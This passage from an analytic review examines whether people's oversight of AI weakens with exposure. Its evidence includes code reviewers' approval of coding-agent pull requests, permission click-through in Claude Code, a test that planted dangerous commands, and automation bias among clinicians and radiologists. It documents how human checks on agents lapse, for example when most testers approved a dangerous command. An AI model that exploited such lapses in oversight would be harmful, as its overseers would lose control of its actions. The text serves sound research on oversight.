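Yu and colleagues studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests in a public dataset of work by five coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin. These people submitted 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, and also divided the reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half.

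| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Do neither | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

A change in who was reviewing probably doesn't explain the rise in approval from the first tenth of reviews to the last. It could if Yu and colleagues sorted all the reviews by review number. The first tenth would then contain roughly everyone's first three reviews, while the last would contain only reviews by the most prolific people, who may always have been more lenient. The paper's description of the method leaves this open. However, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, sorted reviews by how far each person was through their own history. It included only the 173 people with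 at least 20 reviews, and its approval rates were almost identical to the first paper's, at 27.9% in the first tenth and 42.8% in the last. The close match suggests that both papers scaled the tenths to each reviewer, in which case the same people appear in every tenth.

The average rise is also too large to be chance, at about five times its standard error. It is much harder to tell which individuals changed. Yu and colleagues report that 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same. But the typical reviewer did only 17 reviews, or about eight in each half, so one extra approval would raise her approval rate for that half by 12 percentage points. If she had a constant one-in-three chance of approving, the difference between her two rates would still have a standard deviation of about 23 points, close to the 25 points observed across reviewers.

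The approval rate is also a share of reviews, not of pull requests, and one pull request can go through several reviews. If reviewers eventually approved every pull request exactly once, a rate of 30.1% would mean about 3.3 reviews per pull request, and 36.8% would mean about 2.7. Part of the rise could therefore come from pull requests needing fewer rounds of review, rather than from reviewers accepting changes they would once have rejected. Pull requests might need fewer rounds because the code had improved or because reviewers asked for less.

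### Compared with human code

Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects to check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general.

| Month in 2025 | Agent code approved | Human code approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30.7% | 37.8% | −7.1 points |
| June | about 39% | 29.1% | about +10 points |
| July | 41.7% | 22.2% | +19.5 points |

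Between January and June, the relative shift was

(39 − 30.7) − (29.1 − 37.8) ≈ +17 percentage points

This is a shift of about 0.47 standard deviations, which is large compared with most of the label penalties in experiments on stories and art. But only half of it comes from reviewers approving more agent code, and the rest comes from their approving less human code.

General leniency would have raised both rates, so it can't explain this pattern, but a change in the kind of work humans submit might. For example, reviewers might approve 50% of easy changes and 25% of hard ones, whoever wrote them. If half of human changes are easy, reviewers approve 37.5% of human changes. If developers then hand most of the easy work to agents, so that only a sixth of human changes are easy, the approval rate for human code falls to about 29%. The rate for agent code also rises, because agents now do more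 of the easy work. Yu and colleagues found that the median size of agent changes stayed about the same, which counts against this explanation, but size is a crude measure of difficulty.

The comparison with human code also doesn't follow the same people over time. Of the 1,851 people who reviewed human code, 728 also reviewed agent code, and Yu and colleagues found only 26 with enough agent reviews in both an early and a late period to compare. The January and June figures may therefore come from different people. The July figure for human code is especially uncertain because it is based on 207 reviews, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

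### Testing the habituation explanation

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits their results best. They had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that reviewers' trust was justified, but they did look for signs of falling effort. Reviewers whose approval rate rose tended to comment less (correlation −0.56), and those whose rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review.

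Comments are a poor measure of effort, though, because reviewers often write them to explain what is wrong. Someone who approves more will usually comment less, however carefully she reads. In the most extreme case, approvals would contain no comments and all other reviews would average 1.4. The share of reviews that don't approve fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, so the overall average would fall from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, which is nearly the whole observed decline. Reviewers sometimes comment on code they approve, so the rise in approvals probably explains less of the decline than this. A fairer test would compare early approvals with late ones, and early requests for changes with late ones.

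Yu, Liu and Zhang examined 10,104 of the comments that reviewers did write and found no steady decline in variety of vocabulary, references to specific code or suggestions for action. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. If reviewers had stopped paying attention, their comments would probably have become shorter or vaguer. But this is only moderate evidence against habituation, because a reviewer who overlooks half the faults could still write careful comments about the rest.

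In the follow-up, Yu, Liu and Zhang did detect one change. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each comment as a list of numbers, and found that a reviewer's early and late comments differed more than two random halves of her comments did. They interpret this as a drift in each reviewer's style. But people tend to write several comments on the same pull request within a short time, so early and late comments could differ because they are about different code, even if nobody's style or attention had changed.

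#### Experience or the passage of time

All the main agents received updates during 2025, so approvals could have risen because the code got better. To account for this, Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had done. The average coefficient was positive for experience (0.11) and close to zero for the date (−0.007). They attribute the rise to reviewers' experience.

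The model can't separate the effects of experience and date very well. For someone who reviews one agent change every Monday, the two increase together at a constant rate, and no statistical method can determine which one matters. Most reviewers were less regular than this, but with about 17 reviews each, they provide little information. The effect of date may also be larger than its small coefficient suggests. If the coefficients are per review and per day, ten reviews add 1.1 to the prediction and 100 days subtract 0.7.

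Among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, the approval rate rose by 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. Yu and colleagues argue that such similar rises suggest a change in the reviewers rather than in one agent. But several agents could have improved at once, and hardly anyone had reviewed code from two agents often enough for a direct comparison. Among all 400 reviewers, the rise was clearly above zero only for Copilot, at 9.1 points.

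Reviewers also responded more slowly, with the median time between a pull request and its review rising from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 in the late half. That time includes the wait before the reviewer opened the change, so the increase suggests a longer queue more than slower reading. Reviews that took longer to arrive were not detectably more likely to end in approval, so there is little sign that a backlog pushed reviewers to approve.

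Habituation fades after a break, so a better test would be whether people in the same records approve less when they return from several weeks away.

### More agent code gets a review

Yu and colleagues studied what reviewers decide, but some code is never reviewed. Agarwal and colleagues measured how often this happens. They sampled 3,000 GitHub projects that had received both agent and human pull requests, and retrieved the full history of 2,860 of them up to February 2026.

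In mid-2025, these projects merged over half of their accepted agent changes without any human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, while the share for human changes stayed near 14% throughout. Relative to human changes, the unreviewed share of agent changes fell by about 38 percentage points, which looks like a large tightening of review. The median time to merge an agent change also rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human changes rose from about five hours to eight.

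Projects seem to have skipped review selectively. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactors (which reorganize code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human changes, the share varied only between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects chose which agent changes to review based on their risk.

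A change in the mix of projects could account for some of the trend. In every month, the typical project merged almost no agent changes unreviewed, so a minority of projects must have produced most of the early unreviewed merges. If projects with stricter review adopted agents later, the overall rate would have fallen even without any project changing its practices. The share of projects that merged all their agent changes unreviewed also fell, from 34% to 13%, but later adopters could have lowered this figure too.

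#### Why approvals and coverage can both rise

Agarwal and colleagues note that their trend runs opposite to the weakening oversight that Yu and colleagues describe. Both trends can be real, because Yu and colleagues studied what individuals decide when they review, while Agarwal and colleagues studied how many changes a project reviews at all. The trends also mostly cover different periods. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, and most of the fall in unreviewed merges probably came after that.

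Reviewing a larger share of agent changes could itself raise the approval rate. Suppose a project at first reviews 50 of every 100 agent changes, and 30% of those reviews end in approval. It then starts reviewing another 38 of every 100 that it used to merge unread. These are mostly simple changes, so 46% of their reviews end in approval. The overall approval rate rises to 37%, even though reviewers have not lowered their standards and the project has become stricter about merging changes unread.

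Even if individual reviewers grew less attentive, the project could still catch more faulty changes if more changes were reviewed. Suppose that 50 of 100 faulty changes skip review and reviewers catch 60% of the rest, or 30. If only 12 skip review later and reviewers catch just 40% of the rest, they still catch about 35.

#### What counts as a review

In these figures, a pull request counts as reviewed even if the only person who commented on it was the developer who told the agent to write it. The table shows who took part, averaged over the whole period with each project counted equally. This averaging is why the share without review is much higher than the 12% for all agent changes in February 2026.

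| People taking part in the review | Agent changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent changes get more or less independent review than human changes depends on who counts as the author, and Agarwal and colleagues stress that both definitions are defensible. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent changes got an independent review, compared with 48.0% of human changes. If the agent is a tool, that person is checking her own work, and the figure for agent changes drops to 25.4%.

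Whether a developer can be the only reviewer of code she assigned to an agent depends on what review is for. If she reads the code before merging it, she may well catch faults, since she didn't write it. But she chose the task and the approach, so she may share the agent's misunderstandings, and if she is the only reviewer, nobody else on the team learns how the code works.

Usage records can't show why review is changing, so Agarwal and colleagues studied what developers say about it. They used a language model to help analyze 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and built a theory from them. In these accounts, heavy workloads and polished-looking code make reviewers read less closely, while inconsistent output from an agent makes them more skeptical and more careful. Growing exposure to agents could increase all of these at once, so it has no single predictable effect. Some developers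 also describe a loop in which people who skim code learn less about it, and so become worse at reviewing the next change. Their standards may be the same, but they are less able to tell whether a change meets them. Agarwal and colleagues offer these as hypotheses, and acknowledge that some of the posts may themselves be AI-written.

### Asking for more explanation

Reviewers often say they are stricter with AI code. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience, almost half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed its automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

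| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | −12.6 points |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | −18.4 points |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | −18.0 points |
| Refactor | 52.3% | 19.7% | −32.6 points |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | −10.9 points |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | −0.8 points |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% | −4.2 points |
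| Security | 8.4% | 5.4% | −2.9 points |

The gap was largest for refactors. A developer who refactors code promises that the program will behave as before, but automated tests check only the behavior somebody thought to test. Reviewers may trust a colleague, but not an agent, to have preserved the rest. The gaps look small for the riskiest changes partly because few people would accept those from anyone without an explanation.

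These differences probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI code always came after the one about human code, which encouraged people to contrast the two, and its wording emphasized human explanation more. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper bounds on that effect.

A reviewer can also want more explanation of AI code without holding it to a higher standard. In the threshold model, a reviewer could require the same quality from AI and human code but start out less sure that the AI code has it. Many respondents wanted to know that a person understood the change and would look after it. Of the 200 people who described how they had adapted to AI code, 59.5% mentioned checking its purpose, its origin or who was responsible for it, and 62.5% mentioned testing it more actively, for instance by running it themselves.

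This emphasis on responsibility may help explain why Butler and colleagues found no penalty when Microsoft engineers reviewed code with a note saying the author had used AI. The note still named a human author, whereas the survey was about changes that AI had largely produced. The engineers also had real code to judge, while the survey respondents had only a description. But some engineers may have missed the note. In reviews with written feedback, engineers mentioned AI 12% of the time when the note said the author had used it, and 3% of the time when it said the author had not.

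Rahman and colleagues' survey doesn't show whether exposure changes the demand for explanation. They found no sign that the gap depended on how long people had been reviewing code, but they didn't report testing whether it depended on how much AI code people had reviewed. They asked respondents about this, so the comparison should be possible. But people who dislike AI code may avoid reviewing it, which would make exposure seem to increase tolerance more than it does.

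#### How stricter reviewers can approve more

Reviewers can say they are strict while their approval rates rise, because they can turn work away before formally reviewing it. In the survey, 64.9% said a vague or generic AI-written description would make them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request, and 66.5% wanted automated tests to pass before they started. For example, if reviewers formally review 100 agent changes and approve 30, their approval rate is 30%. If they later ignore the 20 worst and approve the same 30 of the other 80, the rate rises to 37.5%, even though they have accepted nothing they would have rejected before.

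Stricter entry rules could also lengthen the wait for a review. About 13% of respondents said they now review AI pull requests last. If the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' data did the same, the longer waits would be because they gave agent code lower priority, and a high approval rate would be a poor measure of their opinion of it. The Stack Overflow surveys found that by 2025 developers in general were using AI tools more but viewing them less favorably.

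Survey respondents may have exaggerated how carefully they review code, since careful checking is a professional virtue. A study could measure any exaggeration by comparing their answers with their own review records.

### Letting an agent act without asking

Developers who use a coding agent supervise it before anyone reviews a pull request. In Claude Code, they can approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, or let the agent act without asking and interrupt it if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares these two kinds of supervision among users with different amounts of experience.

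People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.

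The figures fit Anthropic's view that experienced users have switched to stepping in only when needed, but they don't show that people supervise as much as before. A user who approves every step can stop the agent at each one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. If interruptions depended only on whether approval was manual or automatic, and each session had the same number of turns, the observed rise would require users to interrupt 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval. That gap is wide enough that some experienced users may also have become more watchful, or may have been doing harder work that needed more correction.

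Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than concern about quality. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

#### Who becomes an experienced user

The figures compare accounts with different amounts of use, and people who keep using a tool differ from those who give it up. The analysis covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026. Few ordinary users would average the roughly five sessions a day, including weekends, needed to reach 750 in that time.

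Selection alone could double the rate of automatic approval. Suppose 20% of new users always approve automatically, the rest never do, and nobody changes. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of the users who do. Following the same accounts from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the rise comes from people changing their behavior. Some of that change would still come from people learning where the setting is, since Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default.

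Experienced users may also have better reasons to trust the agent. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a language model rated how well users understood their task in about 400,000 sessions. Novices' sessions ended in clearly verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate or higher expertise. Subject expertise differs from experience with Claude Code, but if knowledgeable people get better results, they are more likely to keep using it and have more reason to let it work alone.

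The agent was also improving. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, though people may also have started using Claude Code for different work. Among Anthropic staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. We would expect this pattern if staff were calibrating their trust to the agent's performance, but staff at the company that makes the agent are not typical users.

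Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest stretches of unsupervised work, the top 0.1% of turns, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that heavy users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed.

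### Approving 97% of requests

When Claude Code asks permission to carry out an action, users approve 97% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users are clicking through without reading.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users have stopped paying attention. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they haven't stopped exercising judgment altogether. They may be concentrating on the decisions that matter most to them, though someone can also reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach.

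An experiment that planted dangerous commands gives much better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is barely higher than the rate at which ordinary users reject requests of any kind.

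Because the dangerous commands were planted, an improvement in the AI can't explain this decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests beforehand may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. Testers also worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own files at risk, and may have taken less care than they would at work.

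It is also unclear whether the decline was habituation or calibration, because testers who had seen fifty harmless requests in a row had reason to expect another. Showing some testers a few risky requests early on would have helped distinguish the two. The experiment also had no human-written commands for comparison, so it doesn't rule out that people become just as careless about requests from a colleague.

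Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people interpret these results because it sells Claude Code, which is more useful when it can work without stopping. In February, the company argued that experienced users were still supervising actively, and advised against rules that require people to approve every action. In August, it argued that people often approve actions by reflex, and announced that an automated check would replace most permission requests by default. These descriptions of users are hard to reconcile fully, but both support asking for permission less often. The figures may well be accurate, but Anthropic chose which comparisons to publish, and an analysis that followed the same accounts over time would have been more informative.

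Future approval data from Claude Code will be harder to interpret. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in the automated mode unless the user had chosen another setting. Users will therefore approve far fewer actions themselves, whether or not they trust the agent more.

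## Clinicians and patients judging AI medical advice

A doctor who follows a wrong AI suggestion may never find out, because the patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere for help. Clinicians therefore have fewer chances than software developers, who often discover faulty AI code when the program breaks, to learn how far to trust an AI system. The lack of feedback also makes it harder for researchers to tell whether clinicians' trust is justified.

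### Draft replies to patients

Many hospitals let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and answering takes a lot of clinicians' time. Since 2023, some hospitals have used large language models to draft the replies. The clinician sees the draft beside the patient's message and either starts from it or writes a reply from scratch.

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied 162 clinicians at Stanford during a five-week pilot in July and August 2023. When a draft was available, the average clinician started from it 20% of the time. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, reported a figure of 58% for 919 replies that 100 clinicians sent at a Dutch hospital in Groningen between March and June 2024. The difference between the two figures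 doesn't show that clinicians became more receptive to AI drafts over time.

The teams calculated their averages differently, but correcting for this widens the gap. Garcia and colleagues calculated a rate for each clinician and then averaged the rates, so a clinician who sent five replies counted as much as one who sent five hundred. Pooling all the replies, as the Groningen team did, gives a rate of about 14% for Stanford.

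A bigger problem is that both teams measured "use" by counting clicks on a button that starts a reply from the draft. In Groningen, clinicians often clicked it and then replaced nearly all of the draft, and Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues note that some may have clicked by accident. The team found a word match of at least 10% between the draft and the sent reply in only 227 of the 919 replies.

| Share of replies | Stanford, 2023 | Groningen, 2024 |
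|---|---|---|
| Started from the draft, average of clinicians' own rates | 20% | |
| Started from the draft, all replies pooled | 14% | 58% |
| Started from the draft, gastroenterology only, pooled | 19% | 30% |
| Matched at least 10% of the draft's words | | 25% |

The clinicians and their work also differed. Stanford's pilot covered primary care and gastroenterology, while Groningen's covered 14 specialties and gave drafts only to clinicians who had completed a mandatory online course. Use at Groningen ranged from 21% in oncology to 95% in neurology and 100% in orthopedics, so a hospital with more neurologists would have reported higher use even if its clinicians thought no better of AI. Comparing only gastroenterology narrows the gap to 11 percentage points, but nurses sent most of Stanford's gastroenterology replies, so this comparison still mixes professions.

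Neither figure measures how use changed within a hospital. Stanford surveyed 73 clinicians before and after its pilot, and they rated the drafts about as useful as they had expected. They also reported less mental burden, although clinicians in the pilot spent no less time on messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Groningen's 58% therefore looks more like an exception than part of a rising trend.

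### Six weeks with the same doctors

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, followed the same physicians at UC San Diego through three three-week periods in 2023. They randomly assigned 25 volunteers to get AI-drafted replies immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians, who had not volunteered, got none. The table shows medians for each message.

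| Group | Measure | Before | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts from week 1 | Reading time | 26 s | 31 s | 31 s |
| Drafts from week 4 | Reading time | 25 s | 29 s | 32 s |
| No drafts | Reading time | 21 s | 22 s | 23 s |
| Drafts from week 1 | Reply length (characters) | 214 | 304 | 276 |
| Drafts from week 4 | Reply length (characters) | 276 | 252 | 287 |
| No drafts | Reply length (characters) | 210 | 211 | 212 |

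Reading time runs from opening the patient's message to starting a reply, so it includes time spent on both the message and the draft. Tai-Seale and colleagues estimate that having drafts increased reading time by 22%, with a margin of error from 5% to 41%. Part of the increase may have had another cause, since the second group's reading time rose from 25 to 29 seconds before it had any drafts.

The first group's reading time stayed at 31 seconds in weeks 4–6. Physicians who had begun to skim the drafts would probably have sped up, so there is no sign of habituation. But six weeks is short, and the total could have stayed the same even if physicians spent less of it reading the draft and more of it thinking about the patient.

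Replies in the first group grew by 90 characters when the physicians began receiving drafts, then shrank by 28. The physicians may have become choosier, cutting more from the drafts or using fewer of them, or they may have received simpler questions.

### Acting on alerts in Kenyan clinics

A longer and more detailed record comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during visits. If the model finds a serious problem, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, the clinician sees a red alert and must acknowledge it, but can then ignore it.

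From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who saw an AI tool's alerts with 49 who did not (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). The tool also ran silently for the second group, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received.

| Share of visits | Clinicians | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
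| First check was red | Saw alerts | 45% | 35% |
| First check was red | Saw no alerts | 45–50% | 45–50% |
| Last check was still red | Saw alerts | 35–40% | 20% |
| Last check was still red | Saw no alerts | 35–40% | 40% |

Over time, clinicians who saw alerts triggered fewer of them and resolved a larger share of those they triggered. At the start, 45% of visits began red, and if 37.5% ended red, about 83% of the visits that began red stayed that way. By the end, 35% began red and 20% ended red, which lowers that share to 57%. These shares are rough because they ignore visits that turned red later on. If 45% of visits had still begun red at the end, about 26% would have ended red. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from clinicians resolving a larger share of alerts, and the rest came from their triggering fewer.

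Exposure alone probably did not cause the improvement. In the first month, clinicians had the alerts but no coaching, and they left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than colleagues who saw no alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their peers. It also made the tool faster and adjusted which problems triggered an alert. Clinicians may have responded more to their managers and colleagues than to the tool's growing track record. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts had not improved by the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged.

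Clinicians seem to have been at least partly right to act on the alerts. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had seen alerts, found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment and 34% of those that ended with an all-clear. In the first month, they found 4% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with alerts than among those without. The difference was 13% afterwards, though the increase could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped analyze it.

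Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial of the same tool with 103 clinicians from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully 19.5% of the time, partly 57.3% and not at all 23.2%. The panel thought 72% of these responses were unjustified.

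The clinicians still trusted the tool too little by the panel's standard, even though some of them had probably used it for months. But following more of its advice might not have helped patients much. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant effect after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians.

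Neither study included alerts from a human supervisor, so the clinicians might have treated a senior colleague's warnings the same way, ignoring them at first and then learning to heed them.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Experiments on medical images can use cases where the correct answer is known, so they can show whether trust is misplaced. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard BI-RADS scale. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table combines their results with the group sizes in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

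| Radiologists | Number | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the machine suggested the wrong grade, even very experienced radiologists gave a wrong grade more than half the time, although the image showed that the suggestion was wrong. This is strong evidence of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it.

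However, the radiologists did not simply copy the suggestions. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have graded 28 of the last 40 mammograms (70%) correctly. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, inexperienced radiologists graded only about 62% correctly, and very experienced ones 71%. The inexperienced group rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions, and correctly graded about 20% of the mammograms that came with wrong ones. They may also have rejected some wrong suggestions but chosen another wrong grade, so their d′ for telling right suggestions from wrong ones was at least about zero. For the very experienced group, it was at least 0.8. Inexperienced radiologists may therefore have had more trouble recognizing which suggestions to distrust than with trusting suggestions too much overall.

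The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% compares two kinds of case, not two points in time, so it can't measure the effect of the initial run of correct suggestions. That run may well have encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. A radiologist who starts with the Beta(2, 8) belief from the earlier example and knows that the first ten suggestions were right should expect 10% of later ones to be wrong, but 30% were. She would trust the system too much even if she were still paying attention.

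A radiologist who followed wrong suggestions after seeing ten correct ones might have followed them just as often without the correct run. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so there is no comparison group. A better test would give some radiologists a faulty run at the start. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, came closer to this by priming radiologists' attitudes before showing them suggestions, but an attitude is not the same as experience of a system's record.

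RSNA also reports that the radiologists spent less time on each mammogram as the experiment went on. They may have been growing careless, but they were also getting used to unfamiliar software.

#### Comparisons with unaided reading

To measure the harm a wrong suggestion does, researchers also need to know how well people read the same images without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell to 23%, from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among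 very experienced readers could be due to chance.

When an AI wrongly reports no disease, it may cause harm by making clinicians less attentive. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists typically caught 71% of cancers, but only 39% of those the AI had missed, which they also spent less time looking at. A single suggestion can cause this loss of scrutiny in a single case, without gradual habituation.

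The apparent size of the effect also depends on which decision researchers record. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists changed the patient's recommended care to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they had graded the breast image correctly. An experiment that recorded only their grades would have missed these changes.

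### Agreement over ten sessions

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest medical equivalent of the approval records in software. Eight people who regularly report on chest X-rays at two British hospital groups reviewed AI findings on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Each person used one of two commercial AI tools and accepted its output only if they agreed with all of its findings. The study drew the X-rays at random from past patients and the tools received no updates, so better AI can't explain a change in acceptance.

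At one site, acceptance stayed at about 70%. At the other, it followed the curve

log-odds of acceptance = 0.832 + 0.074 × session number

which means that it rose from 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 percentage points.

Even that range may be too narrow, because the model fitted a single trend to all four readers at the site. One reader became more accepting and another less, and none changed enough to meet the study's threshold for a sustained shift. The two sites' trends differ by only about two standard errors, so it is also uncertain whether the sites really differed.

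If they did, exposure to AI is only one possible reason. Readers at the first site were experienced radiographers who had time set aside for the task. Those at the second were doctors in specialist training who did it alongside clinical and on-call work, so they may have accepted more because they were busy or tired.

Luis and colleagues call the rise consistent with automation bias, but acknowledge that it could also be calibration, since they had no independent record of which findings were correct. The readers could not see the original radiology reports, so they could compare the AI's findings only with their own interpretation of the image, which is a weak basis for learning how reliable the AI is. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring software.

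### Learning a tool's typical mistakes

Radiologists who have used AI for years describe trusting it more on some findings than on others. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI for chest X-rays every day for four years. The radiologists said they had learned which findings their tool often got wrong and rechecked those more carefully. Several said they read the X-ray themselves first, then looked at the AI's output and went back to any spot where it differed from their own reading.

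An overall acceptance rate can hide this kind of learning. Suppose a tool reports possible fractures and possible lung nodules equally often, and a radiologist at first accepts 80% of each. She learns that the tool is good at fractures and bad at nodules, and later accepts 95% of the fractures and 65% of the nodules. Her overall rate is still 80%, so in a study like the one above she would seem to have learned nothing.

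The interviews can't show how well the radiologists' rechecking worked, and people tend to describe their own habits favorably. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong also recruited only radiologists who had used the tools for at least three years, which leaves out anyone who soon gave up on them. One interviewee said some doctors are afraid to argue with the AI, so they accept its answer even when it is wrong.

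Self-reported trust was much lower in a survey of 65 American radiologists who read scans remotely. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, asked them about a tool for detecting bleeding in the skull. About half (50.8%) said they trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) said they did when it contradicted their first impression.

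These answers are hard to reconcile with the results of the mammography experiment, but both could be accurate. The survey question assumes that the radiologist has already formed an impression. If she sees the AI's suggestion first, it may shape her impression, and she will then never notice a conflict.

The radiologists may also have had good reason for their distrust. Only 18.5% thought the tool's false alarms were acceptably rare, and even an accurate tool will produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. If 20 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, a tool that flags 18 of those and 5% of the other 980 will produce 67 alerts, of which only 27% are real. A radiologist who sees no bleeding on a flagged scan will then usually be right to trust herself, so she becomes better calibrated as she learns to do so.

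Only 6.2% of the radiologists said they looked less closely after the tool reported no bleeding. Like the code reviewers who answered surveys, they may have overstated how carefully they check. About a third (32.3%) said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, which could lead them to follow advice they don't trust. Del Gaizo and colleagues ran the survey only once, so it can't show whether these attitudes came from using the tool.

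### Advice that patients know came from AI

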